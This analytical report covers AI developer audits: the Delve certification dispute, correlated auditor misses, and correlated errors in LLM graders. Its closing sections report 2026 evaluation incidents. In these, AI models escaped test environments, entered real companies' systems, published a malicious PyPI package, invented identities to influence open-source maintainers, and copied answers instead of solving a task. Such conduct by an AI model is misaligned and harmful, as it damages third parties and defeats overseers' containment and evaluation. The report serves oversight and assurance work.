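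A relying party can find out from the report whether anyone ran such tests. Brown explains that ISAE 3000 allows two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, another party, often the developer, makes the measurements and the auditor gives assurance on the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor makes the measurements. An attestation auditor may still test controls directly, but a reader who fears false records should ask for evidence that the auditor did so.

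### Delve, LiteLLM and Mercor

Some press coverage blames a worthless audit for an earlier breach of LiteLLM, in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, LiteLLM was "allegedly breached because of fake security credentials" from Delve, a company that sells software for preparing audits. In the article's account, attackers then went through LiteLLM to breach Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, and information from that breach helped outsiders reach Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model.

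The links in this chain differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them.

| Link | Standing, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delve's clients received audit reports without real testing | Alleged, with leaked drafts as evidence; Delve denies it |
| LiteLLM obtained its certification through Delve | Reported by the press; LiteLLM later recertified through a rival |
| A false certificate led to the breach at LiteLLM | No public evidence beyond the order of events |
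| The breach at LiteLLM led to the one at Mercor | Mercor confirmed a breach, and press reports tie it to LiteLLM |
| Information from Mercor helped outsiders reach Mythos | Press reports only |

The allegations come from an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former Delve client. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found one identical sentence in 493 of them. The 259 Type 2 reports, in which the auditor tests how controls worked over a period, all contained the same test results. In every one, the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. Some drafts contained the auditor's final conclusion before the client had described its own systems.

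Delve denies faking anything. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that licensed auditors test the controls independently and that only they issue final reports. It also says that similar wording is to be expected because clients adopt standard sets of controls, and that its ready-made board minutes are templates, not evidence. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked documents as drafts in an email that DeepDelver reproduces. DeepDelver says two audit firms handled nearly all recent clients. One of them, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate.

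In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik later wrote that the company "fell short" of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its requirements and had halted any automation involved in audit work. He also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen the documents and used them in a smear campaign.

Standard controls would explain why the reports describe controls identically, but not why they give identical results. It is hard to believe that none of 259 companies lost a customer or changed a key role during the period under test. Delve's better defence is that the documents were drafts, which an auditor could have corrected before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed versions would settle much of the dispute. But by Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test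 the controls. If that draft contained results, they were written before the auditors began testing.

None of this shows that the clients' security was bad. Another client, Scape, argued in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve and that the only question was whether anyone had verified them. A relying party should therefore treat the claims in a discredited report as unaudited rather than false.

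### Whether a bad certificate caused the breach

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the founders' account of the March attack, traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that ran inside LiteLLM's build system, and does not involve the certificate. LiteLLM had not specified which version of the scanner to use, so its system ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. The scanner could read the permanent passwords for publishing releases because all the build steps shared one environment. On March 24 the attackers used the stolen passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python software, where they stayed for about 40 minutes.

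A false certificate could still have contributed by leaving these weaknesses undiscovered. An honest auditor might well have objected to permanent passwords in a shared environment. But a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company lists, and LiteLLM's list may not have covered how the build system chose its scanner, which an outsider can't check without the report.

The certificate might also have persuaded victims to trust the software, but nobody appears to have shown that Mercor read or relied on LiteLLM's report. LiteLLM advertised its certification to enterprise customers and offered them the reports on request, according to TechInformed. But the malware was in a free package that anyone could install without seeing a report, and that other software could install automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect users of its hosted service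 or its official container image.

DigitalToday reported that LiteLLM's technology chief said the company would recertify through Vanta, a Delve rival, and choose its own auditor. LiteLLM announced the resulting Type 2 report in an undated notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Wang traces the October attack to a master key that LiteLLM published by mistake on May 27. The company noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation but never revoked it, and the attackers used it on October 10.

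If LiteLLM already had the new report by then, a certificate from a different auditor did not prevent a second breach, which makes it harder to argue that a better certificate would have prevented the first. This would still be weak evidence, because the notice doesn't give the audit period, and LiteLLM may have exposed the key after it ended. Delve may have failed its clients, but the claim that its certificate caused the first breach is unproven.

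### Presuming that an audit is adequate, or checking again

If every reader repeats the audit, sharing it saves nothing. In the earlier hypothetical example, 100 relying parties spend $1.5 million on a shared audit and light checks, compared with $5 million on separate reviews. If each also ran its own $50,000 review, the total would reach $6.5 million. The developer would have to admit 100 teams, each of which could leak its secrets. Small hospitals could not do the work. And a second team that read the same logs in the same way would probably repeat the first team's mistakes.

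One argument against a presumption is that an auditor who knows nobody will check the report again has less reason to be careful, and a client has less reason to hire a careful auditor. Another is that it lets a single error reach every reader.

Existing schemes fall between the two. Cloud.gov, HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance let a customer reuse a supplier's audit work but leave the customer responsible for the decision.

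A relying party could follow the same division. It can presume that the auditor did the work the report describes, but it must judge for itself whether that work fits its own needs. It should drop the presumption when something looks wrong, such as an auditor who doesn't answer, a conclusion dated before the tests, or results worded identically to another company's.

How much of an audit is worth repeating depends on the size of the potential loss. Suppose a bank would lose $5 million by relying on a false claim, and there is a 10 percent chance that the claim is false. Spending $10,000 to repeat part of the audit is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of missing a false claim by more than 2 percentage points. A direct test of the controls could plausibly achieve that, but rereading the same 60 log entries probably could not.

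### When each reader assumes that another has looked

Each reader of a shared report may take the others' acceptance as a sign that someone has already checked it, so having many readers may not make a flaw much more likely to be found. DeepDelver describes reasoning this way as a customer, assuming that if Delve was good enough for its well-known clients, it had to be doing something right. DeepDelver also claims that quite a few large companies never opened the resulting SOC 2 report and just ticked a box.

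The effect can outweigh the advantage of having many readers. Suppose each careful reader has a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others.

| Readers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that anyone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 percent | 97 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 20 | 4 percent | 21 percent |

In the last row, doubling the number of readers lowers the chance that any of them finds the flaw, because each is more confident that someone else will. The real figures would be even lower, since readers of the same report tend to overlook the same things.

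Buyers can find problems with a shared report by asking for one document behind it, without repeating any audit work. DeepDelver recounts that stricter buyers asked a Delve client to show them the penetration test, an authorised attack on the company's systems, which Delve's policies claimed had taken place. The client had never had one. It could not answer most such questions honestly and lost several deals.

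Relying parties can also divide the work openly. The ten banks could assign one bank to call the auditor, another to compare the audit's scope with the systems they all use, and a third to send an expert to run a direct test. Each would tell the others what it had examined and what it had skipped. A short log attached to the report, with names and dates, would let the insurer see that nobody had yet asked about the backups.

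## Estimating how likely audits are to fail together

A bank that doesn't trust a single audit of the developer can pay for another, but the second audit adds little if it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose the claim about the weights is false, and each audit has a 10 percent chance of missing the defect that makes it false. If the two audits fail independently, both miss it 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail together, both miss it 10 percent of the time, the same as with one audit.

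### Misses with a common cause

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A pump and its backup can fail together if a flood reaches both, or if the same technician wired both wrongly. Engineers describe this with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to an AI auditor and the AI system it examines, since both may run on the same underlying model. The beta factor works equally well for two human auditors.

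With β = 0.2, a fifth of each auditor's 10 percent chance of a miss comes from something that makes both of them miss. For example, the developer may have given both the same list of storage locations, with the research cluster left off. The other four-fifths arises separately for each auditor. The chance that both miss is therefore:

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 2.64 percent

| β | Chance that both audits miss | Improvement on a single audit |
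|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 percent | 9.00 points |
| 0.1 | 1.81 percent | 8.19 points |
| 0.2 | 2.64 percent | 7.36 points |
| 0.5 | 5.25 percent | 4.75 points |
| 0.9 | 9.01 percent | 0.99 points |
| 1 | 10.00 percent | None |

In the earlier example of a $50 million loss and a 10 percent chance that the claim is false, a second audit would be worth $450,000 if the audits were independent, $368,000 at β = 0.2, and about $238,000 at β = 0.5. The last figure is less than the lowest estimated price of an AAL-1 audit.

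Hiring more auditors doesn't remove the common cause. With β = 0.2, a third audit lowers the chance that all of them miss to 2.05 percent, and more audits can't bring it below 2 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that such a limit holds generally for auditors that share components, and note that a single auditor without those components can do better than any number of auditors with them.

### Defects that are hard for everyone

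Two auditors usually don't fail independently, even if they have nothing in common. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why, using the case of programs that different people write separately to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and two programs are most likely to fail together on the hard ones, even if the programmers never met.

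For audits, the difficulty of a defect can be defined as the proportion of competent auditors who would miss it. If a commissioner picks two auditors at random, the Eckhardt–Lee result is:

chance that both miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much defects differ in difficulty. It is zero, and the two auditors fail independently, only if every defect is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

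The effect is much larger when a few defects are very hard to find. Suppose 90 percent of defects are easy to find, such as a former employee's account that still works, and an auditor misses 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, such as a copy of the weights that nobody logged, and an auditor misses 82 percent of those.

- Average chance of a miss: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10 percent
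- Chance that both auditors miss: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8 percent

That is nearly seven times the independent figure. When the first auditor misses a defect, there is an 82 percent chance that it is a hard one, so the second auditor will probably miss it too. Someone who saw only the results might estimate β at about 0.66 and look for a shared tool or a shared mistake that doesn't exist.

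Extra auditors help in this case, because each has some chance of finding a hard defect, but the chance that they all miss it falls slowly. Ten such auditors would all miss a defect 1.4 percent of the time, which is worse than two independent ones. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in programs that vote on the right answer. With a spread of difficulty that they invented but considered plausible, it took 17 programs to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs were assumed to fail independently.

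The result describes the average over randomly chosen pairs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, and a commissioner who chooses auditors for their differences might get a similar benefit. Suppose half of all defects are technical and half organisational. A security firm misses 2 percent of the technical defects and 18 percent of the organisational ones, and an accounting firm does the reverse. Each firm misses 10 percent overall, so if their failures were independent, 1 percent of defects would get past both. If their misses are independent only within each type of defect, the figure is 0.36 percent. Real firms are unlikely to complement each other this well, and both may find the same defects hard.

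### One auditor for six developers

The calculation changes when a single auditor serves several developers. Suppose six developers each have a serious defect and the auditor has a 10 percent chance of missing each one. The expected number of misses is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 whether or not the misses are correlated, but the correlation affects whether they tend to occur one at a time or all at once.

| | Independent misses | β = 0.2 | Fully common cause |
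|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 47 percent | 41 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of missing all six | One in a million | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Independent misses are worse than shared ones when a single failure does most of the possible damage. If criminals could use a stolen model to build a weapon, they would need to steal only one, so a 47 percent chance that at least one of six developers is exposed is worse than a 10 percent chance that all six are.

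A common cause is worse than independent failures when people can cope with one failure but not with six. A hospital whose AI supplier has to shut down can switch to another, unless all the suppliers have the same problem. Similarly, if an insurer covers all six developers, pays $50 million for each missed defect, and faces a 10 percent chance of a miss at each developer, it expects to pay $30 million whether or not the misses share a cause. With $100 million in reserve it can survive two misses, so it has a 1.6 percent chance of ruin if misses are independent and a 10 percent chance if they have a fully common cause.

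Even a small common cause removes most of the protection against a general failure. Moving from independence to β = 0.2 makes missing all six defects 20,000 times as likely but hardly changes the chance of missing at least one. A regulator who tracked only how often individual audits failed would therefore notice little difference between the two cases.

Misses with a common cause also come with less warning. Nine times out of ten, the auditor whose misses all share one cause finds all six defects and appears excellent. An auditor whose misses are independent is more likely to miss one or two and correct its methods before the next round.

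### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two US universities to write the same program separately, without discussing the project with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. They used a different set of cases for each version so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

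The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program. The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would have produced joint failures, a tenth of the number observed.

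Different programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. As far as the researchers could tell, neither a shared tool nor an ambiguous specification caused the joint failures. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others, and programs from the two universities failed together. Two auditors who trained in different places but work to the same criteria could likewise overlook the same unusual place to keep a copy of the weights.

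The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Criticism from supporters of the technique prompted the researchers to publish *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that a system built from separate versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that separate versions are useless. The tenfold ratio is specific to those programs and shouldn't be applied to audits.

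### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Auditors can also add diversity within an audit by supporting one claim with two kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled how much this helps. Their example is a safety system that should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The evidence is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure and a formal check that the system matches its specification.

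The tests depend on an "oracle", which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and the formal check depends on the specification. A single misunderstanding of what the system should do could make both the oracle and the specification wrong.

In one of their examples, each line alone leaves a 12 percent doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. The second line removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, which may well be worth paying for. But multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would give 1.4 percent, less than a third of the model's figure. In another example, where errors in the oracle and the specification are more likely to occur together, the tests alone leave a 7.4 percent doubt, and adding the formal check lowers it only to 6.2 percent.

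Favourable evidence can reduce confidence. For one unusual set of starting beliefs, nearly 18,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6 to 66.8 percent. Such a long clean record may mean that the system is very good, or that the oracle can't detect failures. If an auditor's signature software has reported a match for every pair of models it has compared, the auditor should consider that the software may be unable to detect a difference, and should test it on two models known to differ.

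These figures come from a simplified mathematical model, not from real audits. Littlewood and Wright found the stranger results by searching for them, and take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. Work on AI has only begun to address the question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calculated confidence for part of a safety case about misuse in cyberattacks. It assumed the claims were independent and did not settle how much several different lines of argument would improve the result.

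### When language models grade the tests

Evaluators often have a language model grade test results, as in the earlier study of refusals after fine-tuning. Recent studies suggest that graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. This is a problem for an auditor who distrusts one grader and uses a panel of several, hoping their mistakes will differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. A model that grades others tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself,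 so the graders in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Correlated errors also reduce the information a panel provides. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

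Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Human disagreement explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall compared with independent graders, or 14 percent with a finer measure. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, who measure difficulty by how often the graders themselves fail. Some items may be hard for language models but easy for people, which is a good reason to have people check a sample.

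Better models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each grader | Average error correlation | Worth in independent graders | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 percent | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 percent |
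| Three Gemini models | 87 percent | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 percent |
| Five small open models | 66 percent | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 percent |
| All eleven | 78 percent | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 percent |

The three models in the first row come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the small open models (0.07), so the combined panel holds the most independent information. However, its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models. An auditor worried about missing unsafe responses could still use the small models by sending a response to a human reader whenever any grader objects to it. This would catch more unsafe responses but also produce many false alarms.

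Using a different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of AI judge, though it tested only two judges of that type. Panels can still be useful for some tasks. *GPBam* (2026), which tests models on German law exams, cites a study of exam scripts in which three pooled models agreed with expert markers more closely than the best single model did when the graders had the full marking context.

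All these studies are about models that grade short texts or answer questions. They show that an auditor shouldn't treat three AI graders as three independent opinions, but they don't measure how often human auditors miss the same unlogged copy of the weights.

### Estimating β from seeded defects

To measure how often auditors miss the same defects, someone has to know which defects are there. With the developer's agreement, a trusted third party could plant some and have two auditors work separately. For the two claims in the running example, the planted defects might include a harmless dummy file stored as if it were an unlogged copy of the weights, a working account in the name of someone who has left, and a lightly retrained model presented as the original.

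Suppose the third party plants 100 defects. Each auditor misses 10, and 4 of these are the same. The joint miss rate is then 4 percent, and β is the solution of:

0.1 × β + (0.1 × (1 − β))² = 0.04

This gives β ≈ 0.36, but the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only the 10 defects that the first auditor missed. The second auditor missed 4 of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent. If each auditor's overall miss rate really is 10 percent, β could be anything from 0.03 to 0.73. With 1,000 planted defects and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 0.25 to 0.48. Nobody could plant 1,000 defects in a company's security, but an auditor could easily collect 1,000 responses that experts have already labelled and use them to test a panel of AI graders. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of such trusted examples for this purpose.

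The planted defects also have to resemble real ones. In the earlier example with easy and hard defects, if only easy ones were planted, each auditor would miss 2 percent and both would miss the same 0.04 percent, exactly as if they were independent. This mistake is likely, because the people who plant defects will think of the ones that auditors already know to look for. Auditors may also practise on the same set until they find everything in it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes individual programs more reliable but may also make them more alike.

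### Estimating β from repeated audits

A cheaper method is to have a second auditor repeat a real audit without seeing the first report, and then compare their findings. This comparison cannot reveal the defects that both auditors missed, which are the ones that determine β. When the auditors agree, the result can look much better than it is.

Suppose a developer has 100 defects, 90 easy and 10 hard, with the same miss rates as before. On average each auditor finds 90, and both find about 87 of the same defects. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such overlapping samples, and their usual formula would put the total here at 90 × 90 ÷ 87, or about 93. The two auditors have already found about 93 between them, so the formula would imply that no defects remain, when there are about 7 that both missed. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the two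 samples are independent, which is the assumption in question.

The same limit applies to AI graders. According to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), when nobody knows the right answers, the same pattern of votes could come from either correlated or independent errors. Repeated audits become more informative if a breach or a deeper investigation reveals a defect that both auditors had the chance to find. Such cases are rare, and they overrepresent defects that somebody exploited.

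### Why no value of β should be assumed

No one appears to have published a measurement of β for audits of AI developers. Audits of whole companies barely exist, and measuring β would require at least two audits of the same developer and a reliable list of the problems there were to find.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence for life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare. An audit miss rate of 10 percent would be far easier to study, but someone would have to pay for the audits.

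Some published values are assumptions rather than measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. Their calculation uses a common-cause share of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family, a value they say they chose. The example values in this section, including β = 0.2, are also assumptions. Values from other industries are a poor guide too, because the reasons two pumps stop together have little to do with why two auditors overlook a research cluster. Even a sound measurement would apply only to the kind of defect tested. Two auditors might be almost independent when they look for faulty accounts but miss the same altered models because they use the same signature software.

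Safety engineers often estimate β with a structured checklist of what the components share. An auditor could list shared staff, tools, test questions, suppliers' reports and information from the developer. The list helps rank pairs of auditors, since a pair that shares less should have a lower β, all else being equal. It can't show that β is zero, because auditors who share nothing can still miss the same hard-to-find defects.

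A commissioner without a measured value of β can still decide by repeating the calculation with several values. If a second audit is worth its price at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the exact value doesn't matter. If the answer changes between them, the commissioner should find out what the two auditors share before paying for the second audit.

The estimate should also change when an audit fails. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, raises the probability of common-cause failure for similar components when it assesses a deficiency that could have affected all of them. Similarly, if a bank learns that one auditor missed the research cluster because it was not on the developer's list, the bank should assume, until someone checks, that every auditor who used the list missed it too.

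## Two cases in which a common source failed

Two failures from 2026 show how a shared source can mislead several parties. In one, the same evaluation firm tested models from four competing developers on machines with an internet connection that should have been closed. In the other, investigators at Anthropic made a mistake by relying on a model's written account of its situation, and a monitor that read the same account would have made the same mistake. Neither case was a full audit, but audits will depend on both kinds of source.

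### Irregular's open connection

Irregular, a security-testing firm with offices in Israel and the US, measures how well unreleased models can hack. It often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from another machine. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do, so the sealed test environment becomes the main protection for everyone outside it.

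Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how that protection failed. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Some models then entered the systems of real organisations. Three other developers later confirmed similar incidents.

| Developer | Incidents in Irregular's tests | When they happened | When the developer confirmed them |
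|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, in seven runs | One in January 2026, the others from April | July 30; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | One, affecting one website | Not published | August 4 |
| Meta | One | Not published | Early August |
| Google | Three | May | September |

The developers' own counts add up to nine incidents. In Anthropic's most serious incident, four runs entered the same company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package index. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

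Less is known about the other developers' incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had found no impact beyond the affected site's own data, but that its audit was continuing. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*), but appears not to have published one. Google said it had not needed to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*). Google's model stopped by itself in all three cases, but only after it had entered another company's systems.

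### Whether it was the same fault each time

Irregular's spokesperson told Pardesi, Sultan and Dey of Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. After Google's confirmation, Irregular again said that all the breaches were part of one issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*.

The published accounts agree about the open connection but differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the invented name of the target company matched a real website's domain. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and reports a matching name in only one. OpenAI and Google each also describe a matching name.

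There were probably two faults, an open connection that affected several scenarios and an unlucky name in one of them. The name would have done no harm on a sealed machine, so the connection was the common cause. The companies haven't said whether one setting opened every environment or engineers repeated the same mistake. Irregular's customers have reason to ask, because correcting one setting would fix the problem only if that setting had opened every environment.

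Irregular's statement makes this hard to settle. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also found that the statement gives three different explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure domain that the initial check missed, and the chance that someone registers a domain after the test is designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last.

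The August statement does not give the dates of the incidents or their total number. It says that Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its three incidents until September. Someone relying on the statement would have known of only three affected developers when there were at least four.

### Who was responsible for sealing the machines

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The two companies in effect shared responsibility for sealing the environment. Anthropic wrote the instruction saying that the model had no internet access, and Irregular ran the machines that determined whether this was true. Irregular points out that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so an open connection would not always have looked like an error to its engineers.

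Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had thus counted a supplier's control as protection without evidence that anyone had tested it. OpenAI also told its models that they had no internet access, so at least two developers made the same unchecked assumption about the same supplier.

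Opinions differ on how basic the mistake was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, a competing testing firm, thought that even an evaluator who followed every best practice would probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt has the better argument about this mistake, since the models did not have to break out of anything. Fredrikson's point applies better to incidents in which models had to break out of the test environment.

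### How Anthropic found six runs among 141,006

According to published accounts, Anthropic found the fault and Irregular then told the other developers. Anthropic was looking because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of one of its test environments and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its old test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, and on July 27 it notified Irregular. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also entered a real website during OpenAI's evaluations.

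Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. At first it could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. A random sample of 59 runs would have had a 0.25 percent chance of including any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have needed to read about 55,000 runs. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

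Irregular gives other reasons why the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of activity that looks malicious, so ordinary monitoring software flags permitted actions too. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record's article that spotting such incidents is essentially what Irregular is supposed to do.

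The open connection would have been much easier to find than its consequences. Before the tests began, someone could have checked for it by trying to reach an outside website from inside a test machine. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path among the measures that would have helped. A commissioner choosing between a large sample of old records and one direct test of the environment should have started with the test.

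The figure of six runs later proved incomplete. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that the first review had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agents had missed a set. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review missed this incident because its search had never included those transcripts, not because it had misread them, just as the developer's list had left out the research cluster.

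Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan covered far more material, but its accuracy is uncertain. It found all four known incidents, but with so few to test it on, it could still miss as many as 53 percent of such cases (at 95 percent confidence). Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models and might share some of their blind spots.

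### Similar incidents with other causes

Irregular was not involved in several of the other incidents reported in 2026. Robinson (2026) warns against treating them as one escape repeated several times. The article is written for legal and security professionals and acknowledges help from AI tools.

| Case | Who ran the test | What went wrong with the boundary | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Irregular, for four developers | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic, in old records |
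| Hugging Face | OpenAI | The models exploited a previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Internet access allowed on purpose, without clear limits on its use | The institute's security monitoring |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | The list of permitted websites was too broad | Frontier Security |

According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation, in an environment whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages. The models got past this restriction, whereas Irregular's tests had none. A check for direct internet access would have caught Irregular's fault, but OpenAI's environment might have passed it.

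The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could work more like real attackers. It told them which simulated networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by models from another developer. Robinson attributes the most serious episode to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which invented identities to influence the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm.

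The institute also detected its incident faster than Irregular did. The evaluation started on July 25, and monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. WDBO's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* quotes the institute as saying it contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovery. The earliest known incident in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, copied answers from a public website instead of solving the task in a test that the UK institute wrote and Frontier Security ran. The test's network rules permitted access to the website, and the model did not enter anyone's systems. Another evaluator had trouble in October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed its site and impersonated staff,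 but did not access private data.

Irregular's fault therefore explains the incidents at four developers but not the wider pattern. Most of these cases combined a capable model, few active safeguards and a task that rewards finding a way around obstacles. Containing such models is hard, and evaluators with nothing in common may all fail at it, like Knight and Leveson's programmers. A developer could have avoided this open connection by replacing Irregular with another firm, but it would still have had to show that the new firm's environment was secure.

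### A test that leaks and a report that misleads

Irregular's environments failed to contain the models, which harmed outside organisations. None of the published accounts shows Irregular telling anyone that a dangerous model was safe. That would be a different failure, harming people who act on the audit's conclusion. A test can fail at either containment or accuracy without failing at both.

The evidence of a common-cause failure in containment is strong. Four developers with separate security teams used the same supplier, and models from all four got into real systems. If the developers' checks had been independent, at least one would probably have soon caught a fault this easy to test for. Anthropic has admitted that it relied on the supplier's configuration. The other three have published too little to show what checks they made.

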